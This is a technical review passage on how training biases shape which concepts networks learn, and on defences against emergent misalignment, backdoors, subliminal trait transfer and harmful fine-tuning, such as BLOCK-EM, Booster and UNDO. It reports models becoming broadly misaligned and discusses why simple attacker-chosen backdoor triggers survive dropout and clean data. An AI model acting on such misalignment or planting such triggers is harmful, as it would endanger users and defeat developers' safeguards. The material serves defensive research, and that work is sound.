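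Too much disagreement is also a problem, because ensemble members can always disagree by making errors. In *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020), each member is trained to assign a different arbitrary label to the whole unlabelled set, and training stops before the members learn the wrong labels for familiar inputs. The members then disagree mainly on new kinds of input. This method detects unfamiliar inputs that are better suited to human review, but it doesn't remove any concept.

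### Averaging the weights

An ensemble of five networks needs five times the computation of a single network for every prediction. One alternative that avoids this is to average the members' weights and run the resulting network. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) describes weight averaging as one response to the finding that reward-model ensembles were not enough, and *UMM-RM* (2025) similarly merges several specialised parts of a reward model into one network.

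Weight averaging only works if the members' weights are already similar. In the two-weight network that outputs abx, the weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, but their average, (0, 0), always outputs zero. Members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually stay close enough to avoid this, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that such members are also the most likely to share errors. Averaging also leaves only one network, so there is no disagreement to penalise.

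Averaging members' weights can suppress a quirk that only one member has more strongly than averaging their outputs. Suppose one member in five has a quirk that depends on the product of two weights, a = b = 1, and the other four have a = b = 0. Averaging the outputs leaves 0.2 of the quirk, while averaging the weights gives a = b = 0.2 and leaves only 0.04. A quirk with the same weights in all five members survives in full either way. Weight averaging also shrinks a useful feature that only one member has learned to 0.04, so it may lose some of the variety that makes Allen-Zhu and Li's ensembles more accurate.

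## When is the simple, robust concept the unwanted one?

The strongest objection to using uncertainty-aware training for safety is that the unwanted concept may be simple and robust, while the wanted one is complicated. The errors that all members of an ensemble share, for example, are often the easiest to learn. Networks already tend to learn simpler functions among those that fit the data, and weight decay, noise and dropout mostly add to this simplicity bias. In image classifiers, the bias can favour shortcuts such as relying on the background of a photograph. In language models, it may favour general misbehaviour over misbehaviour on a single topic.

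### How a penalty spreads weight to the shortcut

In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) work out how a penalty on squared weights affects a linear model's reliance on a spurious feature. Each input has a core part, such as a boat, which determines the label apart from random noise, and a spurious part, such as the blue water around it, which only correlates with the core. To measure reliance, they put the background of one image behind the object from an unrelated image and calculate the covariance between the model's output and the first image's label. This covariance is zero if the model ignores backgrounds.

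With plenty of data, it is close to

C = θᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σ θ

where θ holds the true weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, P keeps only the spurious part, and τ is the effective penalty. When examples far outnumber inputs, τ is about the same as the chosen penalty λ. When data are scarcer, τ is larger.

Suppose the core and spurious features are single numbers with variance 1 and correlation α, and the label equals the core feature. The formula then becomes

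C = α²τ / ((1 + τ)² − α²)

For α = 0.8, it gives:

| Effective penalty τ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Reliance C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Without a penalty, the model uses only the core feature, which predicts the label perfectly. But a squared penalty on the weights favours splitting the weight between the two features. The squares of two weights of 0.5 sum to 0.5, half the square of a single weight of 1, and the split loses little accuracy because the two features usually agree.

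The model's reliance on the spurious feature peaks at τ = 0.6 and then declines, but only because all the weights shrink. As the penalty gets heavier, the spurious weight keeps growing relative to the core weight, from 17% of it at τ = 0.1 to 50% at τ = 0.6 and 77% at τ = 10.

In this linear example, noise and dropout have the same effect. They make the core feature noisy or sometimes missing, so the spurious one becomes useful as a backup. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on both inputs gives τ = σ², and input dropout at rate p gives τ = p/(1 − p), so a dropout rate of 0.375 produces the peak.

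Choosing the penalty that gives the lowest test loss does not avoid the problem. Bombari and Mondelli prove that this penalty lies in the range where reliance still increases with the penalty. The proof assumes that examples greatly outnumber inputs and that the core inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Some penalty lowers the test loss because it reduces the variance of weights estimated from limited, noisy data. Relying on the background adds little to the test loss, because the test images have the same correlation as the training images. With unlimited data, the best penalty would be zero, and the model would not rely on the background.

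The experiments matched the theory. On artificial Gaussian data, increasing the penalty around 0.1 still lowered the test loss but raised reliance. Reliance peaked at a penalty of about 1 on these data and about 10 on Color-MNIST, where most zeros were blue and most ones red. For CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks, Bombari and Mondelli treated the middle of each image as the object and the border as the background. Adding noise to the border made the background harder to learn. The model then relied on it less, but its test loss was higher.

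Turning off weight decay may not stop a neural network from relying on the shortcut. A two-layer network relied on it substantially in both sets of images even with almost no weight decay. Bombari and Mondelli offer a partial explanation. They prove that a very wide network with a fixed, random first layer behaves like a linear model with an additional penalty on its weights, and that the size of this penalty depends on how nonlinear the network's activation function is. In one test, the network relied on the shortcut with a standard activation function, which added a penalty of about 0.05, but hardly at all with a nearly linear one, which added about 0.005.

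### When more data helps and when less does

Collecting more data can make a network abandon a shortcut, but it can also make it abandon the core feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain both effects by treating learning as compression. A learner chooses the rule that minimises

L + N·D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of bits per label that the rule wastes because its predictions are imperfect.

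Suppose a rule based on colour takes 500 bits and wastes 0.3 bits per label, while a rule based on shape takes 3,000 bits and wastes 0.05. The shape rule becomes the better choice after (3,000 − 500)/(0.3 − 0.05) = 10,000 examples. Suppose also that watermarks reveal where each image came from, and a rule using them takes 20,000 bits and wastes none. It overtakes the shape rule after (20,000 − 3,000)/0.05 = 340,000 examples. A network trained on between 10,000 and 340,000 examples would therefore use shape, as its developers intended.

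Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, training networks to decide whether each digit was smaller or greater than five. Colour was a simple but unreliable clue. Watermarks were highly predictive, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. To estimate how hard each feature was to learn, the researchers trained networks on that feature alone and added up the extra loss before the networks had learned it. The dataset sizes at which the theory predicted a switch between features had a correlation of 0.976 with those at which networks actually switched. Networks stopped relying on colour with less data when it was less reliable, and they needed more data to start using the watermarks when there were more patterns to memorise.

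The measure of a feature's simplicity depends on how quickly networks learn it, so the theory doesn't explain what makes a feature simple. It does predict which feature a network will use when several are available. Real networks also switch from one feature to another gradually, and their features are rarely as separate as colour, shape and watermark.

Marty and colleagues did not vary regularisation, but their formula suggests what it might do. If stronger regularisation doubled the penalty on every rule, the network in the illustration would use shape when trained on between 20,000 and 680,000 examples. It would need more examples to switch from colour to shape, and more to switch from shape to the watermarks, so the stronger penalty would do harm with 15,000 examples but help with 500,000.

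### Strong cues and simple cues

Whether a simplicity bias favours a shortcut also depends on the shortcut's strength. Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, whose position indicated the label. They trained networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with Muon, an optimiser that learns strong and weak patterns at the same speed, then tested them on images in which the pixel indicated the wrong digit. The SGD network classified images by the digit's shape more often than by the pixel, while the Muon network did the opposite.

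As the researchers made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage and Muon became the better choice. They attribute this to SGD learning the features with the strongest statistical signal first. A faint pixel is a weaker signal than a whole digit, but a bright one can be stronger. A single pixel is a concept of the lowest possible order, yet SGD's simplicity bias worked against learning it while it was faint.

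Both networks had learned both features, since a linear classifier could recover either one from the last hidden layer. The optimiser had therefore changed which feature the network relied on, not which ones it encoded. Weight decay may account for some of the difference, because it can itself spread weight to a shortcut. The Muon runs used weight decay of 0.1, and the description of the SGD runs mentions none.

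The activation function also affects which concept a network learns. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, trained networks on images that each combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. ReLU networks relied on the digit. When only the photograph was informative, their accuracy was no better than chance (10%).

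Teney and colleagues then searched for better activation functions. They repeatedly trained networks from scratch and adjusted the function's shape to improve accuracy on validation images in which only one of the two parts was informative. One resulting function made the network rely more on the photograph, and another made it rely more on the digit. The effect was incomplete, and with enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the simpler features. This method can therefore adjust the simplicity bias, but it requires images in which the shortcut fails.

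### Broad misbehaviour as the easier solution

Emergent misalignment may be a more serious case, because the simpler solution is the more harmful one. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and their co-authors fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions unrelated to medicine.

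Researchers tried to confine a model's misbehaviour to medicine by adding good advice on other subjects to its training data. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the training examples contained bad medical advice. Reducing that share to a twelfth removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

Penalizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original on examples from other subjects did keep the misalignment narrow. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. With a weaker penalty, a model could look equally narrow, but the broad misalignment was only muted and came back when the researchers scaled up the model's learned update.

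Soligo, Turner and colleagues then compared narrow and broad solutions of three kinds: a single vector added to the activations, a rank-1 LoRA update and a rank-32 LoRA update. They ran three tests:

- **Efficiency.** They scaled each update up and down and measured the loss on the medical training data. The broad solution reached a lower loss, and usually did so with a smaller norm (overall size).
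- **Stability.** They replaced each update x with √(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y, where y is random noise at right angles to x. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.
- **Reversion.** They removed the divergence penalty from a narrow model and continued training. The model became broadly misaligned.

The broad solution fits the medical examples better, which is odd because the narrow one is designed for them. The broad solution may fit better because the narrow model has to detect a medical question before it gives a harmful answer, and cross-entropy loss penalises occasional failures heavily. For example, if the broad model always gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69. If the narrow model gives it 0.6 on the 95% of questions it detects as medical but only 0.001 on the other 5%, its average loss is 0.83, even though it does better on those 95%.

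However, language models can usually tell easily that a question is medical, so it isn't clear why they would fail even this often. Perhaps pretraining has already given the model an efficient representation of harmful behaviour in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this idea. Adding a small set of directions to the original model's activations made it broadly misaligned without fine-tuning. On Marty and colleagues' account, the model would already have learned most of the broad rule in pretraining, but would still have to learn to restrict it to medicine.

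Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether changing the learning-rate schedule would make a narrow solution easier to reach. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. No schedule gave a meaningfully better-aligned model at a similar or lower training loss. Across most of the models and datasets they tried, misalignment rose as training loss fell.

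Uncertainty-aware training should favour the broad solution here. Weight decay should favour it because it has a lower loss and usually a smaller norm, and noise on the weights should favour it because its loss rises less when the weights are disturbed. These are inferences, because the experiments neither varied weight decay nor added noise during training. The inference about noise is weaker because the stability test used noise proportional to the size of the update, whereas noise of a fixed size would disturb the larger narrow update relatively less.

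### How broad is the misalignment?

The argument depends on a broad solution existing, and some researchers think others have exaggerated its breadth. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misalignment fades with distance from the training data. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how similar 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning examples. The less similar a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so single answers are probably less predictable.

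Format also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Such changes cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. The models also didn't all share one direction for misalignment. In one model, the directions learned from medical and financial advice were very similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), but those learned from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3%.

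I don't think these results contradict Soligo and Turner's. A model that has learned no explicit restriction to medicine can still misbehave more on some prompts than on others. If its behaviour changes smoothly with its internal representation of the prompt, what it learns from medical prompts will carry over more strongly to prompts with similar representations. Training with noise makes functions smoother, so it might make the misbehaviour spread further, though none of these studies tested that.

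*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises a different doubt, about how stable the misalignment is. A few good examples initially seemed to undo it almost immediately, largely because the answers differed in length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. Misalignment that resists random noise in the weights therefore doesn't necessarily resist further training.

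*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compares eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, on eight behaviours such as deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different profiles across these behaviours, so some of what looks like one broad concept may be several. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no misalignment, so it was not just a side effect of fine-tuning.

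Soligo has said that whether emergent misalignment exists depends on how it is defined. On that view, misalignment is broad if it spreads from one subject to another, such as from bad advice about vitamins to harmful answers outside medicine. By that standard, Li and colleagues also found broad misalignment, though it was less uniform than the name suggests. The important point for choosing a training method is that the misbehaviour spreads to subjects outside the training data.

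### Overlapping features as a rival explanation

In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) propose that emergent misalignment arises because features in superposition overlap. Fine-tuning that strengthens one feature also strengthens its neighbours, in proportion to their similarity, so strengthening a feature for careless medical advice might also strengthen a nearby one for cruelty. This explanation doesn't depend on one solution being simpler than another.

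Sparse autoencoders were used to find the relevant features in five models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Features linked to data that cause misalignment were closer to harmful features than were features linked to data that don't cause it. The pattern held for advice on health, careers and law. Removing the training examples closest to harmful features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, much more than removing examples at random did.

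However, two features can be close either because the network is short of space or because their meanings are related. Bad medical advice and cruelty both involve harm to people, so a network with plenty of room might still place them close together. Only overlap caused by a lack of space would disappear in a larger or less crowded network.

Misalignment could come from overlapping features or from the broad solution being simpler and more robust. These explanations lead to similar expectations about weight decay but different ones about dropout. Stevinson and colleagues' vision transformer packed its features into fewer dimensions as weight decay increased, so if overlap causes misalignment, weight decay could make it worse. The efficiency of the broad solution suggests the same effect. Dropout reduced superposition in small models, so using it in pretraining might reduce misalignment caused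 by overlap. But if the cause is the broad solution's simplicity and robustness, dropout should favour that solution. Adding dropout only during fine-tuning would be a poor way to distinguish the two explanations, because the features would already overlap.

### When the unwanted concept is an intricate exception

The same biases should help when the unwanted concept is the complicated one. A possible example is a backdoor, in which an attacker plants training examples that teach a model to misbehave whenever a trigger appears. If the trigger is intricate, the model has to memorise it, and doing so helps only on the planted examples.

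The closest evidence on backdoors comes from experiments on other kinds of exception. Marty and colleagues' networks did not memorise the watermarks until there was enough data to make memorising them useful, and larger sets of patterns delayed this further. In the modular addition experiments with random labels, weight decay of the right strength removed a network's memorised answers but kept the general rule. None of these experiments included an attacker, so applying the results to backdoors is an inference.

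A simplicity bias can also remove an exception in two ways. A network trained on the rule "misbehave if the trigger is present" could drop the misbehaviour or drop the condition. Which is easier depends on the rest of the data. Soligo and Turner's original training set had no examples outside medicine, so dropping the condition did not raise the training loss, and the model misbehaved generally. When good advice on other subjects outnumbered the bad advice by about twelve to one, the model mostly dropped the misbehaviour instead. A backdoored model is usually trained on many ordinary examples without the trigger, so dropping the condition should raise the training loss.

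The attacker chooses the trigger, though, and has good reason to choose a simple one. If a trigger requires five particular words, input dropout at a rate of 0.5 leaves it intact in only 3% of training steps, compared with 50% for a one-word trigger. A single rare word or a bright patch in the corner of an image is a first-order concept, like the bright pixel that SGD learned readily, so noise and dropout would do little to stop a network from learning it.

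A large amount of clean data might do little to stop a network from learning a planted trigger. Suppose a model trained on clean data gives the attacker's chosen answer a probability of 1%. A rule that predicts this answer with certainty saves log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, on each planted example. By Marty and colleagues' formula, a trigger rule that takes 660 bits to describe is worth learning after about 100 planted examples. If the trigger never occurs by accident, that number is the same whether there are ten thousand clean examples or ten million.

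## Can these biases be aimed at a chosen concept?

Weight decay, noise and dropout penalise a concept for its size, its sensitivity or its complexity. If a harmful concept and a useful one match on all three, these methods weaken both equally. A developer who knows which concept is unwanted can instead aim the penalty or the noise at that concept.

Suppose fine-tuning would move a model by 10 units in a direction that the task needs, and by 1 unit in a perpendicular direction that makes the model misbehave. With a squared-error loss in each direction, a penalty of strength λ on all movement leaves

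useful movement = 10/(1 + λ), harmful movement = 1/(1 + λ)

so halving the harm also halves what the model learns. If the penalty applies only to the harmful direction, the useful movement stays at 10 however large λ is. Real directions are rarely perpendicular, so some cost remains. With a cosine similarity of 0.3 between them, blocking the harmful direction completely would also remove 9% of the squared length of the useful movement.

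### A trait hidden in number sequences

Subliminal learning allows a direct comparison of general and directed penalties. It occurs when a language model picks up a trait from training data that have no visible connection to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) instructed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on up to 10,000 of these lists without the instruction. When they asked the student open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, 29.6% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

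The trait can spread because the numbers are, on average, slightly more probable under the evil instruction than under neutral ones. For a list r, the gap is

G = log P(r | evil instruction) − average of log P(r | neutral instruction)

A single list has little effect. The correlation between a list's gap and the student's shift after one training step on it was only 0.05 to 0.27 across models and traits. But when Liu and colleagues grouped the lists by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85.

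Their directed penalty limits this accumulated shift. To find the trait's direction, they used ten system prompts, six of which encouraged ruthless or manipulative behaviour and four of which encouraged care and honesty. They also wrote five questions, each with two harmful and two safe answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Under each system prompt, calculate the original model's average log probability per token for every answer.
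2. For each question, subtract the average for the safe answers from the average for the harmful ones.
3. Subtract the average result under the four neutral prompts, which removes differences between the questions themselves.
4. Keep the few strongest patterns in the resulting table, and take the direction from the average neutral prompt to the average harmful one.

This gives a list of weights w for the answers' log probabilities ℓ. The direction is therefore a pattern in how probable the model finds certain answers, not a direction in its activations. Every five training steps, the researchers measured the student's drift from its starting values ℓ₀ and added a penalty:

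δ = w · (ℓ − ℓ₀)

loss = task loss + λ (ReLU(δ − h)² + ReLU(−h − δ)²)

The penalty is zero while the drift stays between −h and h, a band that allows for ordinary variation between questions. For comparison, they trained other students with a general penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model:

| Training method | Misaligned answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 29.6% | 99.9% |
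| Divergence penalty, strength 1 | 20.1% | 96.4% |
| Divergence penalty, strength 2 | 9.9% | 91.1% |
| Divergence penalty, strength 5 | 3.6% | 87.6% |
| Trait-direction penalty | 6.5% | 99.9% |

The strongest divergence penalty suppressed the trait more than the directed penalty did, but it lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. At strength 2, the divergence penalty lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. The directed penalty did not measurably lower accuracy, although its result varied considerably between the three training runs (a standard deviation of 5.3 points).

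The task probably makes the divergence penalty look unusually harmful. Accuracy here means reproducing the teacher's number lists from the training set. A student can do that only by departing from what the original model would have written, and the divergence penalty discourages this. Near-perfect recall of number lists also doesn't show that the directed penalty left the student's other abilities intact. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directed penalty lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 4.3 points in all five experiments on animal preferences. Four of those preferences had barely spread under plain fine-tuning, so the penalty had almost no visible benefit in those four experiments.

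The animal experiments also suggest that the penalty may not need to target a trait's exact direction. When the teacher favoured owls, plain fine-tuning made the student name owls as its favourite animal 15.4% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the original model. The directed penalty reduced this to 2.0%. Penalising a random perpendicular direction had little effect (13.0%), but penalising a direction built from the same questions with shuffled animal labels worked almost as well as the real one (2.6%). Perhaps it is enough to keep the model's answers about favourite animals close to what they were before fine-tuning. If so, a developer would need to know the subject in which the trait appears, but not its exact direction.

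The test questions also resemble the questions used to build the penalty. At least one of the 50 animal questions appears in both sets, and both misalignment sets include questions about making easy money and getting anything one wants. Penalties built from differently worded questions also suppressed the owl preference, so the effect doesn't depend on one particular wording. It may still be weaker on less similar questions.

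### Blocking features inside the model

A penalty can also act on a model's internal features. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) uses such a penalty against emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice made about 40% of its answers to unrelated test questions misaligned. The aim was to let the model learn to give bad financial advice without becoming generally misaligned, which is harder than preventing both.

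To find the features to block, the researchers first needed a misaligned model. They ran this model and the original on 44 prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to compare the two models' activations in layer 20 of 32. From more than 100,000 features, they selected the 250 whose activation had increased most and the 250 whose activation had decreased most.

Many of these features might change with misalignment without causing it. The researchers therefore added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see if this caused misalignment, and subtracted it from the misaligned model's activations to see if this repaired the model. They kept the 20 features with the strongest effects, considering only strengths that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.

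They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on these features. For a feature with current activation z and activation z₀ in the original model on the same text, the penalty is ReLU(z − z₀)² if the feature rises with misalignment and ReLU(z₀ − z)² if it falls. The other features are not penalized.

A moderate penalty cut misalignment from 40% to 21% with almost no increase in incoherent answers. A much stronger one cut it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. Freezing the layers after layer 20 improved the trade-off, reducing misalignment from 38% to 3% with little added incoherence. Without freezing, those later layers can adapt to get around the penalty.

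Blocking the 20 features found with financial advice also reduced misalignment when the model was trained on other harmful datasets. On average across six datasets, one setting reduced misalignment by 93%, increased incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points and reduced performance on the narrow task by a relative 4.1%. For a similar loss of task performance, BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than a divergence penalty did.

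Choosing the right features and penalty direction mattered more here than in the owl experiment. Penalising 20 random features didn't reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 that had changed most reduced it only partly. Reversing the penalty's direction for some of the features also made the penalty less effective.

However, the misalignment came back after a second pass through the data. About 32% of the answers were misaligned even with a strong penalty, although the 20 blocked features stayed close to their original activations. To find out how it came back, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the retrained model's layer-20 activations with the original model's as it generated each word, and the misalignment disappeared. The signal for misbehaviour was therefore still passing through layer 20, in features they had not blocked.

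A new search of the same layer found other features that could cause or repair misalignment. Their average effect was about 60% as strong as that of the first set. Blocking both sets, 100 features in total, kept misalignment lower during the longer training. BLOCK-EM had suppressed one way of representing the concept, but the training data still reinforced misbehaviour, so the model learned another way to represent it.

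Liu and colleagues' penalty kept working for ten passes through the data, but their training task put less pressure on the model to become harmful. A student can reproduce number lists without becoming evil, whereas each example of bad advice directly rewards harmful behaviour. Liu and colleagues list escape from the penalty during longer training as an open problem.

### Several defences on the same datasets

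General methods sometimes do as well as directed ones at preventing misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice, and compared several defences:

- **Divergence penalty.** This keeps the model's outputs on the training data close to the original model's.
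- **Feature-distance penalty.** This penalises any change in the activations of selected layers.
- **Steering.** The researchers calculate the average difference in activations between answers given under an evil instruction and under a helpful one. They add this "evil" vector to the activations during training and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the bad behaviour, the weights have less reason to learn it.
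- **Inoculation prompting.** This applies the same idea in words, by telling the model during training that it is an evil assistant.
- **Interleaved safe data.** This mixes ordinary helpful answers into the training data.

Kaczér and colleagues also developed a directed version of interleaving. They scored each safe example by how much worse misaligned models predicted it than an aligned model did, and chose the examples with the largest relative difference. None of the misaligned models had been trained on the dataset being tested. The highest-scoring examples were often refusals. The researchers filtered out the refusals because they tended to make the fine-tuned model incoherent.

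These are the averages over the four datasets:

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers to general questions | Misaligned answers on the narrow task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| Divergence penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
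| Random safe data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected safe data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

The last column shows how well the model learned its training task, so higher is better there. The divergence penalty produced the fewest incoherent answers but nearly halved learning of the narrow task. It also prevented the model from learning arithmetic with swapped operators, though it didn't impair the model's ability to learn to answer questions in Faroese. The figures come from single runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

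The results depend on which examples the divergence penalty is applied to. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the harmful training examples themselves. Soligo and colleagues, in the experiment described earlier, applied it to examples from other subjects, so the model could still learn to give bad medical advice. Researchers can therefore aim an otherwise general penalty by choosing the data, but only if they know which subjects the behaviour should not spread to.

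The feature-distance penalty had almost no effect, although BLOCK-EM penalises the same kind of internal change. Misalignment may need only a small movement in a few directions, which adds little to the total distance. A stronger penalty might have worked better, but it would also have limited useful changes.

Steering was the most effective defence during supervised training, but it failed when a smaller model learned mathematics through reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 66% to 91%, and accuracy reached 91% to 94% when safe data was mixed in. With the evil vector added at the strength used in the table, accuracy fell to 38%. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it generates itself, and the vector disrupts those answers.

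Selected safe data gave the best overall balance, with only 5% more training examples. No comparison yet includes both this method and BLOCK-EM.

### Making harmful behaviour harder to relearn

These defences have to be applied during fine-tuning. A developer who releases a model's weights can't control how other people fine-tune it, so some methods try to prepare the model before release.

One such method, representation noising (RepNoise), adds a penalty during safety training that pushes the network's internal representations of harmful answers towards random Gaussian noise, so that they carry less information about the harmful content. Unlike ordinary noise injection, it leaves the representations of other text alone.

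Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, proposed training against simulated harmful updates instead. Let f(w) be the loss on safe answers and h(w) the loss on harmful ones, so that a low h means harmful answers are probable. Their method, Booster, minimises

f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

The term in brackets is the amount by which one small step of harmful training would lower the harmful loss. For a small step size α, it is about α‖∇h(w)‖. Booster therefore steers training toward weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat, so that an attacker's first training steps barely lower it. Sharpness-aware training uses a similar trial step, but on the ordinary loss. Booster calculates three gradients per step and takes about three times as long as ordinary safety training.

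Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 2, now an old model. They also tested Vaccine, a more general defence that uses only safe answers and trains the model to keep giving them when its internal representations shift. They then fine-tuned the protected models to classify film reviews, using data in which 10% of the examples were harmful. This table shows how often the models gave harmful answers afterwards:

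| Defence | 500 examples | 1,000 examples | 2,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 33.7% | 75.3% |
| RepNoise | 13.3% | 32.1% | 73.1% |
| Vaccine | 4.5% | 28.3% | 73.8% |
| Booster | 3.8% | 8.3% | 50.9% |

Booster's protection lasted longest, and it didn't reduce accuracy on the film reviews. But after fine-tuning on 2,500 examples, only 250 of them harmful, about half of the model's answers were harmful. RepNoise made almost no difference. Booster's advantage varied with the fine-tuning task. On mathematics problems, Vaccine did better, with 3.7% of answers harmful compared with 6.4% for Booster. On general instructions, Booster lowered the rate only from 40.7% to 36.7%.

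Booster seems to hide harmful behaviour rather than remove it. Before the attack, the Booster model had a lower loss on harmful answers than the ordinary safety-trained model, so it already gave those answers a higher probability. Its loss then fell more slowly during the attack. A flat region of the loss delays an attacker, but further training can still move the model out of it.

### Damaging the weights before distilling

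Measuring how quickly a model relearns an ability is one way to test whether a method removed it. If the model relearns the ability much faster than a model that never had it, some of the knowledge must have remained in the weights.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed how misleading a model's outputs can be. They trained a small language model on English and Korean and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on both languages until their outputs matched almost perfectly. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A randomly initialised model that had been trained to imitate the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The results were the same when the unwanted skills were multiplication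 and division instead of Korean.

In practice, a developer has no oracle to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used standard unlearning methods to suppress the ability in the original model. One such method makes the model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. They then distilled the suppressed model into a new one that started with random weights. The new model learned the wanted abilities but not most of the hidden ones.

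Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They call this method UNDO. The damaged weights are

w_damaged = (1 − α) w_suppressed + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the original model to destroy and β scales the noise. The undamaged copy then serves as the teacher.

The noise in UNDO is untargeted and damages English and Korean alike. Distillation then restores only the behavior the teacher still shows. Shrinking the weights without adding noise (β = 0) also worked, so the noise isn't essential, and α mattered much more than β.

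More damage to the model made the unwanted ability harder to relearn, but repairing its other abilities then took more training. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computation that retraining needed. RepNoise and a sharpness-aware form of unlearning also resisted relearning at first, but their resistance weakened considerably over 500 training steps. In these small models, UNDO comes closest to removing an ability.

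Results were less clear for Gemma-2-2B, a larger pretrained model, when the researchers targeted knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. UNDO consistently slowed relearning, but it also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.88% on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general performance. Lee and colleagues suggest that they did too little repair training, because they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used.

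Distillation did not pass on the teacher's Korean in Lee and colleagues' experiments, but it did pass on a hidden trait in Liu and colleagues'. Two differences may explain this. Liu and colleagues' teacher was following the evil instruction while it wrote the numbers, whereas Lee and colleagues had already suppressed their teacher's Korean. Liu and colleagues' student also started from the same weights as its teacher, and the trait spread much less between different models. A lightly damaged UNDO student still shares much of its teacher's weights, so it might pick up a hidden trait more easily than a student with random weights, though neither study tested this.

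### Someone has to identify the concept first

All the directed methods need advance information about the unwanted concept, though sometimes not much. With 50 harmful answers to train against, Booster kept the rate of harmful answers after later fine-tuning to 5.1%, almost as low as with 5,000. But a directed penalty based on too few examples can be worse than no defence. The rate was 54% with 20 harmful answers and 66% with five, compared with 34% without any defence.

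Vaccine also relies on someone having already decided which requests are harmful. It never uses harmful answers, but its training data pair harmful requests with safe replies.

UNDO needs labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering would require checking all of it. Those labels still have to be good enough to produce a teacher whose unwanted capabilities are well suppressed. One unlearning method left the teacher with more of the unwanted arithmetic ability and less of the wanted ability, and the student distilled from it was less resistant to relearning.

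BLOCK-EM needs a misaligned model as an example of the failure. Ustaomeroglu and Qu have published the features they found, so developers who use the same model don't have to search for them. A different model needs its own sparse autoencoder and a new search.

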